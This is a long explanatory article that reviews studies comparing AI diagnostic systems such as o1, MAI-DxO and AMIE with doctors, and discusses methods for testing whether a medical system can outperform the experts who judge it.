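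## What do the studies in which AI beat doctors show?

Several recent studies gave AI systems and doctors the same cases and compared their diagnoses. The AI systems did better in most of these comparisons, in one case by 47 percentage points. In others they led by only a few points or not at all, depending on which cases the investigators chose, who the doctors were and what information they had.

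### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran six experiments with o1-preview and o1, two reasoning models that OpenAI released in late 2024. The experiment closest to real care used 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two senior physicians read the text available in each patient's record at three moments and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them. A list counted as correct if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close:

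| Moment | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better physician did. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two. The lead at triage matters more, because staff there have to decide who needs help first with very little information about each patient.

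KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) has a misleading headline, because neither of the two physicians compared with o1 was an emergency doctor. Both specialised in internal medicine, and they worked from records without seeing the patients. Two physicians are also a small sample. At admission, their scores differed by seven patients, which was more than the gap between the better physician and o1.

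The blinding mostly worked. When asked whether a human or an AI had written each list, one scorer answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and named the source correctly for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, this scorer was right almost every time they guessed, so bias could have affected their scores for about one list in six. The other scorer almost never guessed.

The other five experiments used written cases, and the doctors' scores in all of them came from earlier studies:

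| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published hard cases | 143 | Correct diagnosis on its list in 78.3% | Lower, on 101 of the cases |
| Explaining the reasoning in writing | 20, in four stages | Full marks for 78 of 80 answers | Senior doctors 28 of 80, doctors in training 16 of 72 |
| Choosing the next steps in care | 5 | 89% | 34% |
| Working through diagnostic vignettes | 6 | 97% | 74% |
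| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 | About as good as GPT-4 | Much more varied estimates |

The abstract mentions "a baseline of hundreds of physicians". Most of them are in the last row's baseline, which comes from an earlier study that questioned 553 practitioners, including 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. In that comparison, o1-preview had a large advantage on only one of the five cases. The 34% in the third row comes from 46 doctors, who could use reference works and the internet, and the 74% comes from 25 doctors.

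Reusing old scores saves a lot of money, but different people may have marked the AI's and the doctors' answers under different conditions. Two physicians marked o1-preview's answers on the next steps in care, with no new answers from doctors mixed in, so they presumably knew they were marking an AI. Generous marking is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points, but the gap was measured on only five cases, which are weak evidence of how well the model would manage patients in general.

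Brodeur and colleagues overstate their results when they write that o1-preview outperformed the doctors "in all experiments". Its lead on the six diagnostic vignettes could be due to chance, since the estimated difference of 20 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 41. In the 20 teaching cases, it did not list significantly more of the dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses at triage than GPT-4 or the doctors did. The title of the 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, was bolder, but the journal version dropped the word "superhuman".

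### A test in which the system has to ask

In most of these experiments, someone else had already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft leave those decisions to the human or AI being tested. They turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The player first reads two or three sentences about the case. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital who has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil. Antibiotics have not helped her. At each turn the player can ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

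A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case report and reveals only what the player asks for, following rules that physicians wrote. The player must name a specific test, such as a complete blood count, because an order for "blood work" is too vague to get results. The gatekeeper doesn't interpret findings, and the player must order the exact test to see one that would settle the diagnosis.

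Players often request tests that the patient's real doctors never ordered. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but players could infer from this that their line of investigation would not lead to the diagnosis. The gatekeeper now invents a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't mark it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, including both real and invented results, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

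A third model compares the player's diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the player's diagnosis would lead to largely the same treatment. Microsoft's physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. Errors at that rate can't explain the gaps reported below.

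The benchmark also estimates what each investigation would cost. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the player orders a test. Software translates each test into a US billing code and looks up the price in one large health system's 2023 list.

Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another picks tests, a third looks for contrary evidence, a fourth objects to needless expense and a fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model on its own suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked about hand sanitizer early and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

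In the 2025 preprint, one configuration of MAI-DxO solved 79.9% of the cases at an average cost of $2,397 per case. Twenty-one generalists solved 19.9% at an average of $2,963. That is about $3,000 per correct diagnosis for the system and $15,000 for the doctors. The doctors worked only on the 56 newest cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set, so scoring them on the full set didn't exaggerate their lead.

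The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5, lets doctors consult references and adds 325 patients who went from an emergency department to a hospital bed. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalists with references |
|---|---|---|
| 304 published hard cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
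| 325 emergency patients | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The "4 times" in that headline compares the system with doctors who had no references and solved 22% of the hard cases. The system's success rate was 2.3 times that of doctors who could look things up.

MAI-DxO also chose tests that cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. These costs are estimates, and no hospital has saved this money. They leave out the risk and discomfort of a test, the wait for its result and everything that happens after the final diagnosis, so a doctor or AI system that stops early with the wrong diagnosis appears to save money. Nori and colleagues reasonably call their figures first-order approximations, and they used the same price list for MAI-DxO and the doctors.

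### Patient actors and simulated records

Google has tested its medical chatbot AMIE with actors who play patients. Tu and colleagues reported in 2025 that AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians when both consulted with the actors by text chat, and that specialists rated AMIE's consultations higher on most qualities. Saab and colleagues later reported a similar result for chats in which the actors also sent images.

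In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ferber and colleagues tested AI agents in a simulated emergency department with a copy of a hospital record system. On 311 cases, the AI reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians. The AI also requested more of the relevant procedures, 53.5% compared with 38.3%.

This lead of about ten points is much smaller than Microsoft's, and the task was narrower, since every patient had one of eight diagnoses. The simulated patients' replies came from discharge summaries. Doctors write these at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know the diagnosis, and may leave out details that turned out not to matter. A peer reviewer also objected that the simulation returned "N/A" when the AI requested a test that nobody had performed, the kind of clue Microsoft's team had removed from its benchmark.

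### Where doctors stayed ahead

Google also has a study in which doctors outperformed the AI. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe the AI co-clinician, a Google DeepMind research system designed to work under a physician's authority. It can process live video and audio of the patient during a consultation. The investigators wrote 20 outpatient scenarios in which seeing and hearing the patient mattered, and ten doctors in training played the patients in 120 consultations.

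According to The Decoder, primary care physicians scored higher than the AI co-clinician in all seven areas of the assessment. Their lead was widest in spotting warning signs and guiding a physical examination. But the AI matched or beat them on 68 of 140 items. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime scored lower than both in every area.

The doctors' advantage was greatest in skills that the written comparisons barely test. In a text-only comparison, a doctor gets no credit for noticing that a patient becomes short of breath mid-sentence. However, the scenarios favoured such skills by design, just as Microsoft's puzzles favour wide reading.

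This lead may already have disappeared. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) announced in August that a video version of AMIE had shown "expert-level performance" in a randomised study with simulated consultations. AMIE and the co-clinician are different systems, so comparing the two announcements doesn't show how much progress Google made between April and August. Both announcements also come from Google, which built the systems.

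### Rare diseases and tidy records

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes cases because they are difficult and instructive. Nobody in the 304 cases is healthy or has a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false alarms and don't know whether the gains carry over to everyday illness.

Low scores for generalists on such cases are not surprising. Of the 21 doctors in the 2025 study, 17 worked in primary care, and in practice they would refer a patient like this to a specialist. The doctors worked alone and were graded against the published diagnosis. In most cases, a team at the patient's own hospital had eventually reached that diagnosis, with specialists, time and every available test.

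The Microsoft team replies that no single doctor can master the whole range of these cases, whereas a language model combines a generalist's breadth with specialists' depth. They leave open whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital team. The answer depends on what a buyer wants to know. A rural clinic with one family doctor and no specialist nearby would learn something useful from the comparison with generalists, but a teaching hospital would want the system compared with its own referral process, and none of these studies did that.

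AI's lead over doctors was smaller on more ordinary cases. MAI-DxO's lead fell from 47 points on the published cases to 34 on the emergency patients. In the Boston experiment, where the doctors were hospital specialists in internal medicine, o1 never led the better of the two doctors by more than 12 points. The studies' designs differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the cases, but the results don't support expecting a fourfold advantage in a normal clinic.

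Case reports are also tidier than real records, because the doctors who write them have already selected and organised the facts. The Boston records had not been through this process, though they still contained only what nurses and doctors had thought worth asking and writing down. Adam Rodman, one of the senior investigators, told KIOS that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". He doubts that it would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, expects that AI will eventually learn to extract an accurate summary of the problem from a messy real case, a task that many doctors until recently thought would remain a human one.

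Memorization of the published cases seems to explain little of the AI systems' success. OpenAI's o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% of the later ones. That difference is well within chance, although there were only about 34 later cases. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, as on the older ones.

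### Doctors without books, colleagues or patients

In its first study, Microsoft barred doctors from using search engines and other online sources because the team feared the doctors would find the published case itself or an AI-written summary containing the answer. The precaution was reasonable, but it meant the doctors weren't working as they would on a normal day.

In the *Science* version, allowing references raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%, which closed about a quarter of the gap to MAI-DxO. The remaining 47-point gap may be partly because the doctors still couldn't phone a colleague, and they may not have tried as hard as they would for a patient. The 2025 study set no limit on time or tests, but the doctors spent an average of 12 minutes on each case and worked through 36 cases each. More effort might have raised their average, but it probably would not have reversed the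 result on its own, because the best doctor solved 41% of the cases and GPT-4o solved 49% with a simple prompt.

Typing questions to a gatekeeper also differs from ordinary medical practice. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports the objection that an AI agent looked up the answers in existing records, which is unlike talking to a patient. The gatekeeper always understands a precise question and replies in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a trip abroad, misunderstand the question or hide how much they drink. This makes the test easier for doctors as well as AI, but it removes a part of the job that doctors have practised for years and that language models have struggled with in studies cited by Gong and colleagues.

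The early AMIE studies are open to the same criticism, since few doctors see patients by text chat. But the Boston doctors were doing something close to their usual work, reading a record and giving a second opinion, and o1 still did better at triage. An unfamiliar interface may therefore explain only part of the AI's lead.

### Long lists and long answers

A system allowed to name ten diseases is more likely to include the right one than a doctor who names three. For example, o1-preview's first suggestion was right in 52% of the 143 published cases, its full list included the correct diagnosis in 78%, and the list contained something at least helpful in 98%.

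This objection doesn't apply to SDBench, where the AI's lead is largest, because SDBench accepts only one final diagnosis. It applies only weakly to the Boston experiment, where everyone could list up to five diagnoses, although a doctor who stopped at three would have given up two chances to be right. On the 101 published cases for which doctors' scores exist, o1-preview scored higher than the doctors whether its first suggestion or its first ten were counted.

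Length is harder to rule out as an explanation in the experiment on the next steps in care, because doctors may lose rubric points by leaving out steps that seem too obvious to write down. But length can't fully explain the result there either, since GPT-4 can also write long answers and scored only 42%.

### Models that are already out of date

OpenAI had replaced o1-preview long before the results appeared in *Science*. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better. SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* reports that Microsoft repeated its result with GPT-5.5, but that the paper doesn't cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The age of the tested models makes the studies more likely to understate than exaggerate what current AI can do.

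It is a more serious problem for the claim that the simulated panel improves on the model alone. In 2025 the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, and weak models gained the most. With o3, the best model, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which could be chance. The clear benefit there was that tests cost about 40% less. A hospital might find that the newest model does just as well without the panel. Microsoft's researchers argue that several cooperating agents could keep their advantage as models improve.

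### From a diagnosis to a decision

Together, these objections reduce the AI's lead but don't remove it. Several teams, using different cases and scoring methods, found that language models suggested the right diagnosis from written information more often than the doctors in their studies. This is a level 2 result on the six-level ladder for medical evidence, because no doctor used the suggestions and no patient's care changed.

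Emergency doctors often don't need the exact diagnosis at once. Brodeur and colleagues point out that these doctors tend to be deciding who goes first, who needs a bed and what to do right now. A patient with chest pain may need the same monitoring and blood tests whichever of three heart conditions is the cause. Brodeur also warned, in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might get the diagnosis right "but also suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm".

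False alarms could matter even more outside hospital. A system that found 8 of 10 people with a rare disease would score 80% on SDBench even if it also sent 50 healthy people for needless scans and biopsies, because none of the 304 cases involves a healthy person. The emergency set also contains no healthy people, since everyone in it was ill enough to be admitted to hospital.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO next on triage in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Patients will talk to the system directly, which removes the gatekeeper, and some will turn out to have nothing serious. The investigators will compare the system's results with independent assessments by doctors. If the two disagree, the investigators will need to know what later happened to the patient to tell which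 was right.

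## How can a system be shown to be better than the experts who judge it?

To show that a system is better than experts, investigators need evidence that those experts didn't produce. Many comparisons with doctors lack it. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA, Ferber and colleagues' emergency department system, scored 87.8% for agreement with the diagnoses documented in patients' records. If the hospital's doctors recorded a wrong diagnosis and MIRA found the right one, MIRA's answer counted as an error.

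The best evidence comes from a more accurate test of the same organ. If no such test exists, investigators can turn to later events, then patients' own reports, then statistics or logic, and finally other experts. The evidence generally gets weaker in that order.

### A better test of the same organ

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is cheap and widely available, but it records only the heart's electrical activity. An ultrasound scan shows the chambers and valves, but it costs more and is harder to get. Developers can therefore train a model on ECGs and use ultrasound as the reference standard.

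EchoNext is a model of this kind that looks for structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve or a weakly pumping chamber. According to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, its developers used more than a million ECGs paired with ultrasound scans, from over 230,000 patients at eight hospitals, and the model reached an AUC of 0.85.

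A model trained this way can learn signs that no cardiologist taught it. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* explains that such models recognise complex patterns across the whole ECG that human readers can't perceive. Suppose 100 patients have a diseased valve. Cardiologists reading the ECGs suspect it in 50, and the model flags the same 50 plus 25 more. Those 25 would count as false alarms if the model were graded against the cardiologists' readings, but as cases the cardiologists missed if it were graded against ultrasound. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2026 review, notes that EchoNext outperformed cardiologists.

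Results like this can hold up elsewhere. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes a model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, with an AUC of 0.96. A later test of AI for this disease, on patients from Bern, Oxford and Seoul, had an AUC of 0.92.

The method assumes that ultrasound is wrong far less often than an ECG reader and that the two don't tend to err on the same patients. This is reasonable for a badly leaking valve but less so for a borderline one, because a person usually has to interpret the ultrasound too.

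A bigger weakness is that only some patients have a scan, depending on cost, access and whether a doctor refers them. *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation* (Isleyen and Bulut, 2026) discusses a test of a related model on 45,878 patients who all had an ultrasound within a year of their ECG. The median wait was two days, and about three quarters had the scan within 15 days, so most scans probably showed the heart much as it was at the time of the ECG. A scan many months later may show disease that wasn't there before, or miss disease that treatment has since improved. All these patients had been referred for a scan, so the results may not apply to people not suspected of having heart disease.

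### Later events, and the patients nobody tested

A patient's later outcome can also settle a dispute between a system and a doctor. If the system warns of a heart attack in a patient whom the doctor sends home, and she has one the next day, the system was right. Researchers can use cancers that appear between screening rounds in the same way.

However, doctors' decisions often determine which answers anyone learns. This is the selective-labels problem. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department, and doctors test 200 of them for a blocked heart artery. A system flags 100 of the 1,000. Sixty of these were tested, and 30 turned out to have a blockage. The doctors never tested the other 40, so the system's record depends on what the investigators assume about them:

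| Assumption about the 40 untested patients | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None has a blockage | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| They resemble the 60 tested patients | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All have a blockage | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The system flagged these 40 patients but the doctors didn't suspect a blockage, so much of the evidence on whether the system is better depends on them. Assuming that none has a blockage takes for granted that the doctors were right. If we instead assume that they resemble the tested patients, the comparison may favour the system, because doctors can see signs that the record leaves out. Of two people with identical records, the doctor may have tested only the one who was grey and sweating.

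In a 2022 study of testing for heart attacks, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model on emergency patients who had been tested, then used it to estimate the risk for untested patients. Doctors had left many high-risk patients untested, and these patients went on to have heart problems often enough to suggest that the doctors had made mistakes. The study also compared shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer. Patients don't choose their shift, so this comparison gives an idea of what extra testing achieves without relying on the doctors' choice of whom to test.

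Neither approach is perfect. A patient can have a blockage and no heart attack, so an uneventful year doesn't prove the alarm was false. Shifts with more testing may differ in other ways, such as having more experienced staff.

A cleaner solution is to test a random sample of the patients whom only the system flagged. If investigators tested 20 of the 40 and found 8 blockages, they could estimate 16 among all 40, so about 46 of the system's 100 alarms would be correct. The margin of error would be wide with so few patients, and some heart tests carry risks. To learn how many blockages the system misses, investigators would also have to test some people whom neither the system nor the doctors flagged.

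### The patient's own report

Patients can answer some questions better than any expert. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis tend to report more pain than other patients whose X-rays get the same grade from radiologists. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, or the grades might miss something inside it. Researchers can't find out which by collecting more grades from radiologists, because the grades are in doubt.

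Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. The patients were 45 to 79 years old and had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. The investigators trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295.

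They then compared the two racial groups' average pain after adjusting for disease severity, measured first by the radiologists' grades and then by the network's score. The grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's score for 43%. A 10-point gap, for example, would shrink to 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and to 5.7 among those with the same score. *Assessing Pain Research* adds that the network predicted patients' pain 61% better than traditional measures did.

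The result suggests that X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard grades leave out. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the knee study as an example of researchers building an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. By contrast, the cost-prediction program ranked Black patients as less in need because its developers had chosen a poor target.

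A shrinking gap doesn't by itself prove that the network found damage in the knee. A network that merely recognised a patient's race from the image could also shrink the gap, by giving higher scores to the group that reports more pain. Checking that the score predicts pain within each group helps rule this out. Pain reports also reflect mood, sleep and how willing people are to complain. The method works only for conditions that patients can feel, so it can't help with an early tumour that causes no symptoms.

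### Working out accuracy from agreement alone

Latent class analysis estimates how accurate two tests are without anyone knowing which patients are ill. It treats each patient's true state as a hidden ("latent") variable. The best-known version, which the statisticians Hui and Walter published in 1980, needs two groups of patients with different rates of the disease.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system independently read the scans of 1,000 patients at a general clinic and 1,000 at a specialist clinic:

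| Result | General clinic | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Both see disease | 81 | 365 |
| Only the doctor sees it | 89 | 85 |
| Only the AI sees it | 99 | 135 |
| Neither sees it | 731 | 415 |

There are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of the doctor, the sensitivity and specificity of the AI, and the prevalence at each clinic. Each clinic supplies four counts, but they must add up to 1,000, so the fourth follows from the other three. Two clinics therefore give six equations. With π for the prevalence at a clinic, the equation for the first row is:

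share where both see disease = π × Se(doctor) × Se(AI) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp(doctor)) × (1 − Sp(AI))

The first term covers ill patients whom both catch, and the second covers healthy patients whom both wrongly flag. The other rows have similar equations. One clinic would give only three equations for five unknowns. Adding a second clinic with the same prevalence would not help, because its equations would repeat the first clinic's.

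Solving the six equations gives a sensitivity of 80% for the doctor and 90% for the AI, a specificity of 90% for both, and a prevalence of 10% at the general clinic and 50% at the specialist one. The equations also have a second solution, with "ill" and "healthy" swapped, but investigators can discard it because it would make both readers worse than guessing. They can therefore show that the AI is better than the doctor without using a biopsy or an expert panel.

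The first term multiplies the two sensitivities, which is valid only if the doctor and the AI err independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of the ill patients have tumours too faint to show on the scan, so both readers treat them exactly like healthy people. The general clinic now has 125 ill patients instead of 100, and the specialist clinic has 625 instead of 500. All eight counts in the table stay the same, and so does the calculated result, but the AI's real sensitivity is 74% and the doctor's is 66%.

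Investigators can't detect the mistake from the counts, because both explanations fit them equally well. Adding a third reader gives more equations than unknowns, which lets investigators test some of their assumptions. But if the third reader looks at the same scans, they still can't test whether the readers' errors are independent. A blood test could expose the problem because it doesn't depend on seeing the tumour. Shared errors are especially likely when developers have trained the AI on doctors' labels.

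The method also assumes that each reader is equally accurate at both clinics. That may be wrong too, since patients at a specialist clinic often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

### Catching a system in a contradiction

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing a model by looking for answers that can't all be right. If a model gives a patient a 50% chance of surviving one year and a 60% chance of surviving five, at least one of the figures is wrong. An examiner can tell this without knowing either true probability.

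They tested the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns doesn't change who should win, provided castling is no longer possible. Yet it changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. Such failures were rare, with the evaluation moving by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win) in only 0.6% of 200,000 positions. A program can therefore be much better than any human on average and still make individual errors that a beginner can recognise.

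Language models failed more often. When OpenAI's GPT-4 separately estimated the chance that an event would happen and the chance that it wouldn't, the two figures added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the older GPT-3.5, acting as a bail judge, denied a suspect bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

Stronger systems contradict themselves less, but improvement can be slow. Giving Leela eight times as much search cut its failures only three- to sevenfold. Fixing one kind of contradiction also may not fix others. When the investigators told GPT-4 to also consider the opposite of each question, its failures on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains a model to pass a known check may therefore learn little about its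 reliability elsewhere.

Researchers have since used similar checks on medical AI. Wu and colleagues tested models on the original NOHARM cases and on variants with irrelevant details changed, and the Microsoft stress tests included trivial changes to the prompt. In both, the models' answers often got worse. But medicine has fewer strict rules than chess. A high white blood cell count can be a sign of serious infection, but so can a very low one, so a rule that risk must rise with the count would mark sound predictions as errors.

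Consistency checks can prove that a system has made an error, but not that it is good. A program that answered "50%" to every question would pass the checks on opposite questions, reworded questions and conditional probabilities, though its forecasts would be worthless. The checks also can't show which of two contradictory answers is wrong. Fluri and colleagues accept that passing the checks doesn't justify trusting a model.

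### Sending only the disagreements to experts

When a system contradicts the answer key, evaluators can ask more experts which was right. Reviewing only these disagreements inflates the system's score, but it saves experts time because they are a small part of the cases. It is also fair up to a point, since any advantage the system has over the key will show up in them.

Suppose a system matches the answer key on 900 of 1,000 X-rays, for a score of 90%. A panel reviews the other 100 and sides with the system on 40, which raises its score to 94%. Nobody reviews the 900 matching answers, 30 of which are wrong. If the panel's verdicts are correct, the system is right on 910 X-rays, and its true score is 91%.

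The review can only raise the system's score, because it can restore lost marks but can't take any away. Even if the panellists tossed coins, they would side with the system about half the time and lift its score to 95%. Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit carries the same risk, because it covered only the 107 exam questions that all twelve models had missed and so would not have found faults in questions that the models got "right". If the benchmark's owners corrected only the faults that the audit found, none of the twelve models' scores could fall.

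The reviewers are also experts. Elangovan and colleagues argue that when two doctors disagree and a third decides, the third doctor's answer should count as one more opinion, because a different third doctor might have decided the other way.

Investigators can remove most of the inflation by adding a random sample of the agreements to the cases the experts review and hiding the source of each answer. In the example, a sample of 90 of the 900 agreements would contain about three shared errors, which would suggest about 30 in all. The experts would still miss any mistake they share with both the system and the key.

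### Proposals for a test beyond expert level

*Humanity's Next Medical Exam* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (a comment in *Nature Medicine*, 2026) address how to test medical AI beyond expert level. The *Nature Medicine* comment comes with a survey of eight studies that compared AI with physicians. It reports rapid progress in clinical reasoning but concludes that the studies don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care, since most used simulated vignettes and well-organised case histories.

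The survey also describes nine benchmarks, most of which test more than medical knowledge. One, SCT-Bench, has 750 script concordance questions, which ask how a new fact should change a diagnosis or treatment. A model with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice exams may still do badly on it. NOHARM's safety scores also correlate only moderately with scores on existing benchmarks of general ability and medical knowledge. Both findings support testing these skills separately.

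The difficulty is that at least six of the nine benchmarks get their standard from experts:

| Benchmark | What it compares an answer with |
|---|---|
| ReXrank | Existing radiology reports |
| SCT-Bench | The range of answers from an expert panel |
| HealthBench and HealthBench Professional | Criteria written by physicians |
| NOHARM | Specialists' ratings of possible actions |
| MedHELM | Criteria defined by experts and applied by several LLMs |

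A system can outscore individual doctors on these tests by meeting the experts' standard more often than the doctors do. But it gets no credit for a correct answer that the experts would reject, so the tests can't detect the kind of ability that "superintelligence" suggests.

Others want more realistic tests. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cites research in which models did worse when information was incomplete or when they had to revise a decision as new details emerged.

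Grading the whole process, as Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues recommend, could expose such weaknesses, but the experts' own limits could again affect the grades. A chess master who graded Leela's moves by how sensible they looked might mark down some of its best ones. Some parts of the process are easier to judge, such as how many scans were ordered or whether a dose is dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys. In the MIRA study, specialists who didn't know whether a recommendation came from the AI or a human found no dangerous drug interactions and no wrong doses for patients with kidney problems, according to The Decoder. Such a review can rule out errors that specialists recognise, but it can't show that a plan is better than theirs.

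To show that a system is better than the experts, a test would need cases in which a scan, a biopsy or a later event established the correct answer for every patient, including patients no doctor suspected of being ill. Collecting such cases would be slow and expensive. They would also test diagnosis better than treatment, because nobody can see how the same patient would have done on a different drug.

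### Choices that no later fact can settle

Suppose a woman with incurable cancer can take a drug that typically gives 14 months of life, most of them with severe nausea, or one that gives 11 months with few side effects. A system recommends the first and her doctor recommends the second. If she takes the first drug and lives 14 months, the forecast was accurate, but that doesn't show the recommendation was right. Another patient with the same disease and the same forecast could sensibly choose the second.

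Experts' ratings are a poor guide to such choices. Google compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 simulated cases that ran over several visits. AMIE's overall plan for the first visit was rated appropriate in 95% of cases, and the physicians' in 72%. That difference may reflect real mistakes by the physicians, such as a missed test. But a specialist could reasonably call either cancer drug appropriate, and one who preferred a particular drug would be expressing a value the patient may not share.

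Investigators can still test parts of the decision. They can check whether the forecasts of survival and side effects are well calibrated, and whether the patient understood them. They can ask her later whether she would choose the same drug again, although she will have experienced only one of the two. They can also check whether the system's advice is consistent. If it recommends the harsher drug more strongly after she says she dreads nausea, and nothing else has changed, its advice is faulty whichever drug would have been better for her.

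## Does it matter that nobody can say how a system reaches its answers?

Investigators can compare a system's answers with biopsies and later events, and check them for consistency, even when nobody understands how the system works. That is the case for most image-reading systems and all LLMs. But a system may give good answers in one hospital for reasons that don't hold in the next.

### Too complex to follow, or kept secret

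Some systems are opaque because nobody can follow the computation. DenseNet-121, a neural network common in X-ray research, turns an image into a diagnosis using about eight million numbers set during training. The numbers are public, but nobody can read them as a rule such as "a cloudy patch in the lower lung suggests pneumonia".

Other systems are opaque because the vendor keeps the data or design secret. The first Epic Sepsis Model was simple, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient, but Epic treated the details as proprietary.

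If evaluators can't follow how a system computes its answers, they can't easily predict how it will behave with patients unlike those in the test. A doctor who sees that a formula adds points for an antibiotic order can tell that it will do worse before anyone suspects an infection. With a neural network, evaluators have to run experiments to find such a dependence.

Secrecy also prevents evaluators from finding out whether the test patients were in the training data, where the healthy and ill patients came from, or whether the product on sale is the version in the published study. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested several encoders, networks that turn an image into numbers for a simpler model to use. The makers of one encoder, RAD-DINO, had published a list of its training images, which included 91% of the team's chest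 X-ray test images. The team could therefore repeat a key part of the analysis without RAD-DINO. If the list had been secret, they might never have known about the overlap.

A contract or a law can end secrecy, but publishing everything about DenseNet-121 would still leave eight million numbers that nobody can interpret.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to see what such networks learn. Like the earlier teams, they took their positive and negative images from different sources. The positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from scientific papers, and the negative ones from 112,120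 X-rays at a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, therefore also distinguished positive images from negative ones.

The networks did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. To find out why, the team swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. In one pair, this multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size had as much effect.

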